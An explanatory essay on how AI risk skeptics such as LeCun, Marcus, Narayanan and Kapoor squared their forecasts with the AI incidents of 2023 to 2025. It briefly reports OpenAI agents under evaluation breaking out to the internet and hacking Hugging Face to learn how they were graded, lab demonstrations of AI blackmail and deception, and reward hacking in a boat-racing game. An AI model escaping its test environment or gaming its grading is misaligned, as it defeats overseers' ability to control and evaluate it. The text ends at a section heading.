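# How AI Risk Skeptics Read the AI Incidents of 2023 to 2025

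## The skeptics, their claims and the incident record

AI risk skeptics are researchers and writers who doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) is likely to cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, a danger usually called existential risk. Few think AI is harmless. Between 2023 and 2025, journalists, courts and companies documented hundreds of cases in which AI systems harmed people. Most involved fraud, faked images and video, false information, or bad advice from chatbots, and none was a catastrophe. The skeptics had made quite different claims, so whether this record supports them depends on what each had claimed.

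### Four skeptics

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Yann LeCun*, he became a professor at New York University in 2003 and joined Meta, the owner of Facebook, in 2013. The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* that he left at the end of 2025, after seven years as chief AI scientist, to found a company in which Meta remained a partner. That company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, works on "world models", which are meant to understand physics and plan actions, whereas language models predict the next word. Fortune (2025) reported that it was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion. Both jobs are relevant to his views, because limits on AI research would have applied to Meta while he was an executive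 there, and his low opinion of language models is also an argument for AMI Labs' product.

Gary Marcus is an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at NYU. According to Hampshire College's *Gary Marcus 86F*, he founded two AI companies, one of which Uber bought, and wrote the book *Taming Silicon Valley*. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development but did not sign the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that came out soon afterwards, as he discussed with the Taipei Times that June.

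Arvind Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy, according to Princeton University's *Bio* of him. Sayash Kapoor earned his doctorate at Princeton, is moving to the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor, and is a founder of STABL, a non-profit that studies how society can adapt to advanced AI, according to the university's *Bio* of Kapoor. They wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in 2025. They are expanding the essay into a book, so they too have a stake in its thesis.

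### Four claims under one word

"Skeptic" covers at least four claims, and a person can hold one while rejecting the others.

The capability claim is that current systems are too limited to threaten humanity, and LeCun makes it most plainly. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported that in Seoul in October 2026 he called an AI takeover science fiction and argued that, outside mathematics and software development, AI reproduces knowledge people already have. That exception is large, because a program needs software skill to break into a computer. LeCun's claim is also limited in time, since he had conceded in 2023 that there was "no question" machines would one day outsmart people, according to Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*. Marcus held a looser version, telling the Taipei Times that extinction did not much concern him "at least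 for now", because the scenarios were not concrete.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep rising indefinitely. They deny only that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who work with its help. Their case therefore does not depend on AI being weak. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that anyone nudged towards their view by the disappointment might have misunderstood that view.

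The engineering claim is that people can make dangerous systems safe, or leave them unbuilt. LeCun, as Taylor recorded in Paris, said that operators could switch an AI off at its data center, and that when a design turns out to be unsafe, "you just don't build it". He compared the worry to asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. The argument holds only if builders notice the danger in time and have a reason to stop, and Marcus doubts that the present builders meet those conditions. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) wrote that AI agents, systems that take many steps by themselves with tools such as a browser, should come off the market like cars with defective brakes. A recall presupposes that somebody can repair the brakes, so he is objecting here to the companies' conduct more than he is denying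 that safe design is possible.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept half of the engineering claim. Their essay lists fail-safes, circuit breakers and the rule of "least privilege", under which a program gets only the access its task requires. They expect much less from training a model to refuse harmful requests. A request for a persuasive email does not show whether it comes from a marketer or a thief, so they think the main defenses against misuse have to be outside the model, in spam filters, browsers and staff training.

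Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is the institutions claim, that slow adoption, regulation and ordinary organizational caution limit the damage AI can do. They stress that diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, takes far longer than invention. In the guide, they argue that risks arise when somebody deploys a system, and that many limits on its power are external, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. On their view, a system that misreads instructions would fail at small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. The key question is whether serious harm can occur before deployment, since most of these checks would not yet apply to an agent that escaped during testing. Marcus has much less faith in existing institutions. "We're just not ready," he told the Taipei Times, a month after asking the US Senate for a new agency to govern AI.

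The last claim is that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, wrote that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the real risks worse. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, similarly told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence was a science-fiction topic that did great harm once it dominated debate. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, then inequality, job losses and the decay of public information matter far more than a machine takeover. LeCun instead told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that warnings from AI executives are "incredibly destructive" because they terrify the public and damage the industry.

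| Claim | LeCun | Marcus | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: current systems cannot threaten humanity | Yes | For now | Not their argument; they expect capabilities to keep rising |
| Engineering: people can make dangerous systems safe or not build them | Yes | Doubts that today's companies will | In part; the main defenses lie outside the model |
| Institutions: slow diffusion and rules limit the damage | In part; he expects gradual progress | No; he wants new regulation | Yes, their central claim |
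| Distraction: extinction talk crowds out present harms | In part; he stresses public fear and harm to the industry | Yes | Yes, if AI is a normal technology |

Different evidence would count against each claim. A much stronger model would weaken the capability claim but not the institutions claim. An agent that escaped from its test environment would count most directly against the engineering claim. The distraction claim could survive both developments. It could also fail while the others held, if worry about extinction turned out to have led to rules that also reduced fraud.

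### What counts as an AI incident

An AI incident is an event in which the development or use of an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm to people, property or rights, though institutions differ on whether near harm counts. In *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a "hazard". The OECD also has two more severe categories: the serious incident, which includes deaths, and the AI disaster, which disrupts a community and tests or exceeds its capacity to cope. Globaia reproduces the full scale. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, counts near harm as well. To judge whether AI played a relevant part in an event, Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research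 Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell its editors to consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system.

Incidents also differ in where the fault lies. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm on purpose. The explicit deepfakes mentioned in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) are misuse, and the software that made them may have worked correctly. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system fails at its job. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) takes an example from the AI Incident Database, in which a chatbot on a helpline for people with eating disorders advised them to diet.

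Narayanan and Kapoor call a system misaligned when it works as designed or commanded but acts against the intent of its developer or user, because the design or command failed to capture what that person wanted. Their textbook case is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling forever to hit the same targets, which earned points without finishing the race. That hurt nobody, but *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes a case with a victim. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents under evaluation reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. LeCun blames badly built test environments and told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He meant this as reassurance, but it comes close to describing misalignment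 as Narayanan and Kapoor define it, which suggests that much of the dispute over such cases is about how to classify them.

No single actor is responsible for systemic harm, and it often can't be tied to a date. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay notes substantial job losses among copywriters and translators, and no single event caused these losses.

### What the databases collect

The AI Incident Database depends on people who submit public documents, mostly news stories. Its editors group all reports of one event under one number and write a short neutral summary. They record allegations without judging whether each is true. *From Incidents to Insights* contrasts this with aviation, where investigators examine crashes. It cites critics who complain that press reports seldom give developers enough detail to avoid repeating the mistake.

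The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and passes on clusters of stories that touch on AI, and language models then sort these into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD acknowledges that the result is probably only a subset of what happens. It changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since, so a rise or fall across that date may reflect changes in the sorting. The daily yield is also uncertain, because the methodology gives it as around 10 in one place and as an average of 30 in another.

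The AI Incident Database records a risk only once it has caused harm or nearly done so, a definition that McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) called "eventy". Atherton and McGregor accordingly tell editors to presume against including forecasts, failures confined to testing, and statistics that cannot be broken down into particular events. As a result, the database contains little of the evidence that most alarms people who fear misalignment, such as the 2025 laboratory demonstrations of blackmail and deception by AI models. It also lacks much of the skeptics' best evidence, because it usually leaves out cases in which safety engineering worked. A robot that detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down usually does not count as near harm, whereas one that stops only because a passing worker cuts the power does. The database also misses most of the systemic harm that Narayanan and Kapoor consider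 the larger problem.

The entries also don't include how many people used the systems. Reported chatbot failures could double because the chatbots got worse, because twice as many people used them, or because more reporters covered the failures.

### Three readings of the same record

Some skeptics see the incidents as confirming what they already believed. LeCun told Forlini that he has "zero concerns" about the agent break-ins of 2026 because better oversight and design would have prevented them. He had been saying the same about AI safety for years. Marcus can cite the fraud and falsehood of the same years as the present harms he had warned about. Both may be right, but an interpretation that fits every event this easily deserves some suspicion.

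Others see even small incidents as a new reason to worry. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on normal accident theory, which holds that severe failures are inevitable over time in complex systems. On that theory, minor failures are early samples from a distribution whose most severe outcomes nobody has seen yet. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) compared the 2026 cases to a cockroach in the kitchen, which usually means an infestation. This inference is sound only if small and large failures share a cause. Deepfake fraud and an agent that evades its operators mostly do not, so a long list of deepfake frauds is weak evidence about the risk of agents evading their operators.

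One could also hold that the incident record is weak evidence about extinction either way. Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason in their account of "speculative" risk. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of striking the Earth in 2032. The figure reflected their uncertainty about its orbit, which further measurement resolved. Narayanan and Kapoor think catastrophic misalignment is a risk of this sort, which may turn out to be zero once researchers know whether its assumptions hold for real systems. Counting last year's meteorites would not have helped the astronomers estimate the risk from YR4. A tally of chatbot errors helps about as little in judging whether a capable agent would seek power, though a single well-documented case of an agent working around its limits might be very informative.

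### When a success counts as vindication

A correct forecast supports a view only to the extent that the event was more probable on that view than on the rival one. If both sides thought the event likely, it favors neither.

The absence of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2025 does very little to favor LeCun, who called the threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023, over the chief executives who took it seriously that same week. Taylor reported that 42 percent of 119 chief executives at a Yale meeting said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within five to ten years. Even the 8 percent who chose five years were speaking of 2028, so they also expected humanity to survive to 2025. The absence of a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against a prediction of disaster by 2024.

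Claims about particular events allowed sharper tests. Marcus told the Taipei Times in 2023 that elections would go to whoever was better at spreading disinformation. Someone who trusted voters and existing safeguards would have predicted otherwise, so the 2024 elections could test the two views against each other. Narayanan and Kapoor also made a testable prediction. They imagined a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and tries to steal them, and they wrote that such behavior would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. A critic who thinks commercial pressure is stronger than caution would expect the company to patch the robot and keep selling it.

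## Forecasts, open letters and the first harms, 2022 to 2023

Most of the skeptics' early forecasts date from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Marcus drafted the most specific one slightly earlier, in August 2022, for a list of predictions for 2023 that *Wired* published that December. He later described it in *A few dark words about chatbots and death* as a prediction that 2023 would bring the first chatbot-related death, perhaps by suicide. The forecast is easier to check than most of what the skeptics said that year because it had a deadline and named a kind of event that newspapers would report.

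### The Belgian suicide of March 2023

In March 2023, Belgian newspapers reported that a man, identified under the pseudonym Pierre, had killed himself after talking for about six weeks with Eliza, a character on the chatbot app Chai. His widow blamed the conversations. Marcus wrote about the case a week after the first report and linked it to his forecast. He quoted Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalization, who called the death "a serious precedent".

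The public evidence that the chatbot contributed is mainly the widow's account and the messages that reporters saw. This is stronger evidence than timing alone, because the messages record how the chatbot answered a man in crisis. But they can't show what he would have done without the app. He was already in distress, which may have led him to the chatbot in the first place. The case is plausible but unproven under the AI Incident Database's test for whether a system played a relevant part.

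Marcus became more confident about the chatbot's role over time. In his first post he wrote that a chatbot was "(arguably) involved". On May 16, 2023 he told US senators that an open-source language model "seems to have played a role" in a person's decision to die, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). He was evidently referring to the Belgian case, though he did not name it. He added that the model had never referred the person to human help. In the later post he wrote that his prediction "came to pass" and called it "on-target".

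Marcus can fairly say his forecast was correct, since he had predicted only a death *related* to a chatbot. But the forecast was not very risky. Hundreds of thousands of people die by suicide every year, and tens of millions were using chatbots by early 2023, so some of those who died would have been talking to one. The forecast would be better evidence of Marcus's judgment if someone had confidently predicted the opposite. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close when he told the same hearing that his company's models refused to produce content encouraging self-harm. But Eliza ran on another company's app, so the Belgian death did not test OpenAI's safeguards. Later deaths, some of which led to lawsuits, offer better evidence about those safeguards.

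Two other critics of the industry, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, also used the case. According to their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a reviewer of their book *The AI Con* noted that it discusses Pierre as one of AI's first casualties. Bender, Hanna and Marcus could think that a chatbot could help kill someone without believing in superintelligence.

### The pause letter

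By then Marcus had largely stopped writing about technical questions and turned to policy. He told the senators that the reason was Sydney, a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023 and that advised a *New York Times* journalist to get a divorce. Marcus had expected the new systems to make things up, but he was surprised that Microsoft kept Sydney on the market, because companies had withdrawn two earlier systems, Tay and Meta's Galactica, after similar trouble. Microsoft instead limited the length of Sydney's conversations.

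The episode is also relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's later prediction about the paperclip-stealing robot. The comparison is loose, because an embarrassing chatbot harms its maker much less than a thieving robot would. Still, Microsoft patched its product and kept offering it, as Narayanan and Kapoor's critics would expect.

In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (March 2023), Marcus separated the dangers of existing AI from those of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. He thought existing systems already posed enormous risks, whether or not superintelligence was near, and that future ones might be harder to control. He declined to choose between the two concerns and wrote that scolding people for worrying about the "wrong risks" helped nobody. He agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, that it was reasonable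 to start worrying about dangers more than a year or two away. He did not hold the distraction claim then, and his position is hard to reconcile with his 2026 complaint that end-of-the-world fantasies had made the real risks worse.

The same month, Marcus signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. By his count, about 27,000 people had signed by the time of the hearing. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether he really endorsed a moratorium, Marcus replied that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to pause deployment but let research continue. He said a company that planned to release a system to 100 million people should first have to make a safety case, arguing that the benefits outweighed the harms, which outside scientists could examine. The company could release the system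 to a million or ten million people sooner, and find the problems while they were still small.

He also agreed with Senator Cory Booker that nobody was going to pause, and said he had signed to draw attention to the problems. His signature is therefore poor evidence that he shared the fears of the letter's more alarmed supporters. Like the claim about institutions, his distinction between research and deployment does not cover an agent that escapes during testing.

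Narayanan and Kapoor rejected the letter in a reply that March. They argued that it raised the right subjects (misinformation, work and safety), but that on each one it described a speculative danger and left out one that was already hurting people. They worried less about floods of deliberate propaganda than about people relying on tools that make mistakes. They expected AI companies to exploit workers and gather power well before machines took every job. On safety, the letter's supporters feared losing control of civilization, while Narayanan and Kapoor pointed to leaks of personal data and attacks on chatbots connected to other software.

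The Senate hearing included small examples of the errors the two Princeton researchers had in mind. Senator Amy Klobuchar said her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it directed voters to 1234 Elm Street, an invented address. Marcus described a chatbot that had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Neither case involved a disinformation campaign. Marcus and the researchers largely agreed about unreliable systems, and he could sign the letter they condemned only because he read it so loosely.

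### Would cheap text bring a wave of disinformation?

They disagreed more about propaganda. Marcus had warned in Scientific American that systems like ChatGPT could create an avalanche of misinformation. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the new systems "can and will create persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", and that outsiders would use them to affect elections and insiders to manipulate markets. He mentioned that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted about 50 websites that bots were already generating. He also expected that as AI fabricated more, people would find it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake. A lawyer had told him that defendants were beginning to claim that plaintiffs had made up genuine evidence.

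Narayanan and Kapoor made the contrary argument in a March 2023 essay about LLaMA, a language model that Meta had offered to selected researchers. After someone leaked its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone with suitable hardware could run it without a company's filters. Many people feared a wave of disinformation. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the bottleneck is distributing disinformation, which had never been hard to produce. Propagandists could already write falsehoods cheaply or pay others to. They still needed accounts, an audience, and a way past the platforms' moderators, and a language model helped little with any of these.

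The leak made this a fairly good natural experiment. If the cost of writing had been holding propagandists back, their output and influence should both have risen once a capable model was free. If distribution was the constraint, output might have risen with little change in influence. Counting fake articles or bot-written websites, as NewsGuard did, can't distinguish between these explanations, because both are consistent with a rise in volume. Testing them requires measuring how many people saw the material and whether it changed what they believed or did. The 2024 elections were the first large opportunity to do that.

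Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for what most people feared in 2023, which was fake political content spread over social networks. It applies less well to voice-cloning fraud, because a thief who clones a relative's voice needs only one victim and a telephone. It also applies less well to popular chatbots, because the companies that run them already have an audience and don't need social media to reach it. Marcus warned that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions", and he cited a paper, not yet peer reviewed at the time, which found that writing with the help of an opinionated language model changed users' views.

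LeCun took the same side. He told senators on September 19, 2023, that the main problem with misinformation is its dissemination, and he cited Narayanan's work in support (Senate Intelligence Committee, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). This view suited Meta as a maker of models, since it implied that releasing LLaMA had done little harm, but it also placed most of the responsibility on companies that distribute content, including Meta as the owner of Facebook and Instagram. LeCun accepted some of that responsibility, saying that Meta had systems to take down dangerous falsehoods about vaccines and elections.

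Altman made a similar forecast. He told the senators that models' ability to manipulate and persuade people was among his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year, although he expected people to adapt as they had to doctored photographs. A correct forecast about elections would therefore have counted against Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun, but it would not have shown that Marcus understood AI better than Altman, the executive he was criticizing.

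### The extinction statement

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many leading researchers and executives signed it, including Altman.

Narayanan, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard wrote a joint reply, part of which the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. The three suspected that most signatories themselves thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could predict. If so, they argued, more urgent risks deserved more weight. They said existing AI was already doing concentrated harm and was sure to worsen inequality, and that governments and companies could use it to undermine freedom.

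Schneier's case gives their suspicion some support. He had signed the statement, but within days he wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He concluded that he should stop signing group statements. His account can't show what most of the other signatories believed, but it is a reason not to count every signature as a belief that AI could cause extinction.

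A far-off danger may not deserve less weight, because how soon work on it should start also depends on how long the work will take. If making advanced AI controllable takes 20 years of research, a threat 20 years away is urgent now. Marcus had accepted a version of this point in March, when he agreed with Hinton. Narayanan and his co-authors could answer that research on a system whose design nobody can anticipate is likely to be wasted, an argument that resembles LeCun's turbojet comparison. The disagreement then depends on whether the AI of 2023 was similar enough to its dangerous successors for safety work on it to apply to them. Marcus thought it might be, at least in part, since he called language models a "dress rehearsal" for whatever came next.

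Marcus, who had not signed, gave his view in an interview published on June 4 (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). As the Taipei Times also reported, he questioned the motives of signatories who were building the technology. If they really saw an existential risk, he asked, why were they working on it at all? Less than three weeks earlier, he had sat beside Altman in the Senate and told the committee that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". The question is fair to put to an executive, but the answer is little evidence of how large the risk is. A person may believe a technology is dangerous and still build it, out of ambition or because they believe a less careful rival would otherwise build it first.

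Marcus's reassurance about extinction was also narrower than the headline suggests. He described a scenario in which somebody uses AI to throw the markets into chaos, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the confrontation ends in nuclear war. He doubted only that such a war would cause human extinction. He said he was worried that companies were building systems "that we don't have very good control over". Many people who feared an AI catastrophe in 2023 would have agreed, and they differed from him mainly over how bad the worst outcome could be.

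### What Marcus wanted the Senate to do

Marcus's testimony also included a forecast about agents, which attracted less attention than his remarks on elections. In the spring of 2023 outside developers had built Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave a language model access to the internet and let it write code and carry out steps automatically. Marcus said that it frightened him and that it might have "drastic and difficult-to-predict security consequences". He was fairly relaxed about systems that only searched the web, but more concerned about ones that could make requests of people or order laboratory supplies. None of the four skeptics came closer in 2023 to describing the agent break-ins of 2026. But he gave no date or mechanism, so nothing in the next few years could have proved him wrong.

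He was even vaguer about more distant dangers, telling the senators that machines able to improve themselves substantially might arrive in 2 years or in 20. He said long-term risk was not "where we are right now" but would need monitoring as systems gained more influence over the world.

Asked for specific rules, he proposed reviewing AI products before wide release, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medicines in the United States. He also wanted an agency to monitor products already in use, with the power to recall them, and public funding to make AI more trustworthy. Altman proposed a licensing agency too, and suggested testing models before deployment to see whether they could copy themselves and escape "into the wild". He and Altman were closer to each other on the need for regulation than either was to LeCun.

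The senators raised two serious objections. Hawley argued that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that oversee them, and that Congress should make it easier for injured people to sue. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for example when someone produces billions of false statements instead of one libel. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles around" any agency without enough money and scientific staff. Marcus wanted independent scientists to examine the models and their training data, which would address this concern in principle, but he did not explain how a government would compete with the companies to recruit them.

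Marcus also warned that his own proposal risked regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Burdensome rules might keep out small firms and achieve nothing else. He saw this as a reason to design the regulator carefully. When LeCun accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025, he treated it instead as a reason to distrust warnings about AI.

### What LeCun conceded about misuse

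At the Paris event on June 13, 2023, LeCun argued that people would simply not build an unsafe AI. Taylor reported that he also called fear of a takeover "a projection of human nature on machines" and opposed keeping AI research "under lock and key". His testimony to the Senate intelligence committee three months later was more careful, as one would expect of a Meta executive in that setting.

In *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, LeCun (2023) conceded that people would use AI for "good and bad ends", and gave phishing scams and misinformation as examples of the bad. He wrote that he understood why the technology made people uneasy and that he had been surprised by how well language models worked. He did not think every model should be open, and he supported common standards, transparency requirements, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave before its release. This testimony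 is consistent with his remarks in Paris, which were about an AI takeover. He was confident that AI would not cause extinction, but not because he believed it was harmless.

His main argument about misuse was that defenders would have the advantage. He told the Senate Intelligence Committee that every kind of attack on social networks had met countermeasures, which relied heavily on AI. He argued that well-meaning people outnumber malicious ones and have more money and education, so AI in everyone's hands should favor defense. The argument works well where a defender stands between the attacker and the victim, as Meta does when it filters posts. It works less well for a private call in a cloned voice, and it does not cover the Belgian case, which involved no attacker.

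Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who testified beside him, made a related objection. He said that even if the good people outnumber the bad ones, accidents happen when everybody is trying to do the right thing. His example was the boat-racing program that Narayanan and Kapoor use to explain misalignment.

LeCun defended the release of Meta's models partly by arguing that open language models had been available for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far". He said Meta had vetted those who could download the first LLaMA and limited it to researchers, but he did not mention that the weights had leaked in March. For its successor, Llama 2, he described thousands of hours of red teaming, testing by friendly hackers at the DEF CON security conference, and rewards for people who reported flaws.

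LeCun's claim about harm is hard to reconcile with what Marcus had told another Senate committee four months earlier, that an open-source model seemed to have played a part in a suicide. LeCun may have meant large-scale harm, or the deliberate misuse that opponents of open models usually had in mind, and his claim is easier to defend on either reading. Even so, three years was a short trial, and the systems were much weaker than those Meta was about to build, so their record gave only limited reassurance about the new ones.

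Ding disagreed about open release itself. He pointed out that a company that keeps a model on its own servers and sells access can set rules for users and enforce them. Once the weights are public, the company can't take them back. LeCun replied, in effect, that secrecy was more dangerous. He expected that in a decade or two people would do nearly everything online through an AI assistant. He said that letting a few companies control such a store of human knowledge would be "too dangerous", so it had to be open.

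Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, pressed LeCun on whether the public should trust companies to test their own products, given what had happened with social media. LeCun acknowledged that the networks had produced side effects that nobody predicted, "perhaps because of some level of naiveté", but said the companies had fixed most of the problems as soon as they could. The concession matters because his Paris argument depends on builders noticing the danger in time. By his own account, engineers at companies like his had failed to foresee the effects of a much simpler technology and had repaired the damage afterwards. That approach is reasonable for limited, reversible harms, but it offers no protection against an irreversible first failure, which is what people worried about existential risk fear.

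LeCun also argued that the dangerous systems did not exist yet. He told Warner that current language models could neither plan nor reason, and he expected later systems to be easier to control because their designers would build in objectives and guardrails. If he was right, Auto-GPT was little more than a toy and Marcus's alarm about it was premature. But LeCun's optimism depended on two technical predictions, that language models would not learn to plan and that whatever replaced them would be safer.

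### How far the forecasts could be tested

In 2023, Marcus, Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun all agreed that criminals and propagandists would misuse AI and that extinction was not the most pressing concern. They differed over where to stop the harm. Marcus wanted to intervene before a product reached the mass market. Narayanan and Kapoor focused on where AI meets the rest of society, such as the platforms that distribute content and the people who rely on a tool's answers. LeCun trusted developers and defenders to fix problems as they appeared, and supported regulating particular products such as driving aids and medical software.

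Their forecasts were not equally exposed to refutation.

| Forecast | Who made it, and when | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot-related death in 2023 | Marcus, December 2022 | No reported case by the end of the year |
| Lies written by AI will affect elections | Marcus, May and June 2023 | Major elections in which such material changed little |
| Freely available models will not bring a wave of effective disinformation | Narayanan and Kapoor, March 2023 | A marked rise in successful campaigns after the LLaMA leak |
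| Agents with internet access may have drastic security consequences | Marcus, May 2023 | Nothing within a fixed time, since he gave no date |
| People will not build a system they realize is unsafe | LeCun, June 2023 | A company that knows of a serious danger and goes ahead |
| Defenders with AI will keep ahead of attackers with AI | LeCun, September 2023 | Growing losses to AI-assisted crime despite better defenses |

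LeCun's June forecast is the hardest of these to judge, because when a company releases a system that later does harm, a defender of his view can always reply that the engineers had not realized it was unsafe. Only internal documents or the company's own published safety tests could show that they knew.

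## Elections, open models and California's safety bill, 2024

Up to two billion people were due to vote in 2024, in countries including the United States, India, Indonesia and Mexico. These elections were the first large-scale test of the forecasts made in 2023 about AI and disinformation. That same year, Marcus and LeCun took opposite sides in a dispute over a California AI safety bill, although neither expected AI to cause human extinction.

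### What people feared

In April 2023 Marcus told Marketplace, in *Without AI regulation, the "information apocalypse" looms, expert says* (2023), that the next US presidential election was going to be "a train wreck". He expected fabricated news stories that looked like the work of real publications, in so many versions that readers could not tell them from genuine ones and would end up believing nothing. The same month he told Kahn (2023), in *Advanced A.I. like ChatGPT, DALL-E, and voice-cloning tech*, that it was hard to see how AI-generated misinformation would not become "a major force" in the election. He thought the tools would especially suit a state such as Russia, whose propagandists try to overwhelm an audience more than to persuade it. That December Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told Fortune (2023) that he expected a "tsunami of misinformation",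 though he said he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, was less alarmed. He told Kahn that people had already written so much misinformation in 2016 and 2020 that language models might not make a noticeable difference. He doubted that fake video would be good enough to matter before 2028. He worried most about audio of a cloned voice released at a key moment in a campaign.

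### The robocall in New Hampshire

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, thousands of voters received a phone call that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telephone networks, traced the scheme in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed a script to an acquaintance at 8:57 the morning before the calls and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. The acquaintance used ElevenLabs voice software and received $150. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls for Kramer, with the caller ID falsified to show the number of a local Democrat campaigning for Biden.

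The FCC fined Kramer $6 million under a 2009 law against deceptive caller ID, which applies regardless of what a call says or whether the speaker is a person or a machine. Kapoor and Narayanan cited the fine as a sign that existing rules already cover such calls, but later events made it a weaker example. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). He had testified that he wanted to alert the public to the dangers of AI. He said he would not pay the fine, though the company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million.

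Biden won the primary on write-in votes. Nobody has established how many people stayed home because of the call, but an essay from Harvard's Ash Center concluded that it did not appear to have made much difference.

### Meta's count

After the US election, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, published the company's own figures in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024). Clegg reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation fact-checkers identified on Meta's platforms during 11 major elections. Meta also took down about 20 new covert influence operations that year. Generative AI had made their operators only slightly more productive, and most of the networks Meta disrupted had struggled to attract real followers. Narayanan, Kapoor and LeCun had predicted this, arguing that disinformation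 is harder to spread than to produce.

Meta had an interest in this result because it owns the platforms and gives away AI models. The figure is also a share of misinformation on every subject, so AI's share of political misinformation may have been higher. It does not measure how many people saw each item, and fact-checkers can label content as AI only if they recognize it. Clegg acknowledged that fake videos about the US election had appeared on X and Telegram rather than on Meta's platforms. American intelligence agencies linked those videos to Russia.

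Safeguards may explain part of the calm. In the month before the US vote, Meta's image generator blocked 590,000 requests for pictures of Biden, Donald Trump, Kamala Harris and their running mates. Many of the requests may have been jokes, but many people evidently wanted such images. Lawfare noted that Anthropic tightened its rules on election uses during the year. But company rules can't be the whole explanation, because anyone could download the trained parameters of an open-weight model for free and run it without those rules.

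Marcus accepted the main result. In *Review of past predictions*, written at the turn of 2025, he judged that AI misinformation had spread as he warned but that its effects were so far "less than I feared". His other warning, that people would find it easier to dismiss real evidence as fake, proved more accurate. PolitiFact reported that Trump had falsely described a montage of his own gaffes, and a crowd of Harris supporters, as AI-generated. Counting deepfakes does not measure this harm, because the footage is real.

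### Seventy-eight election deepfakes

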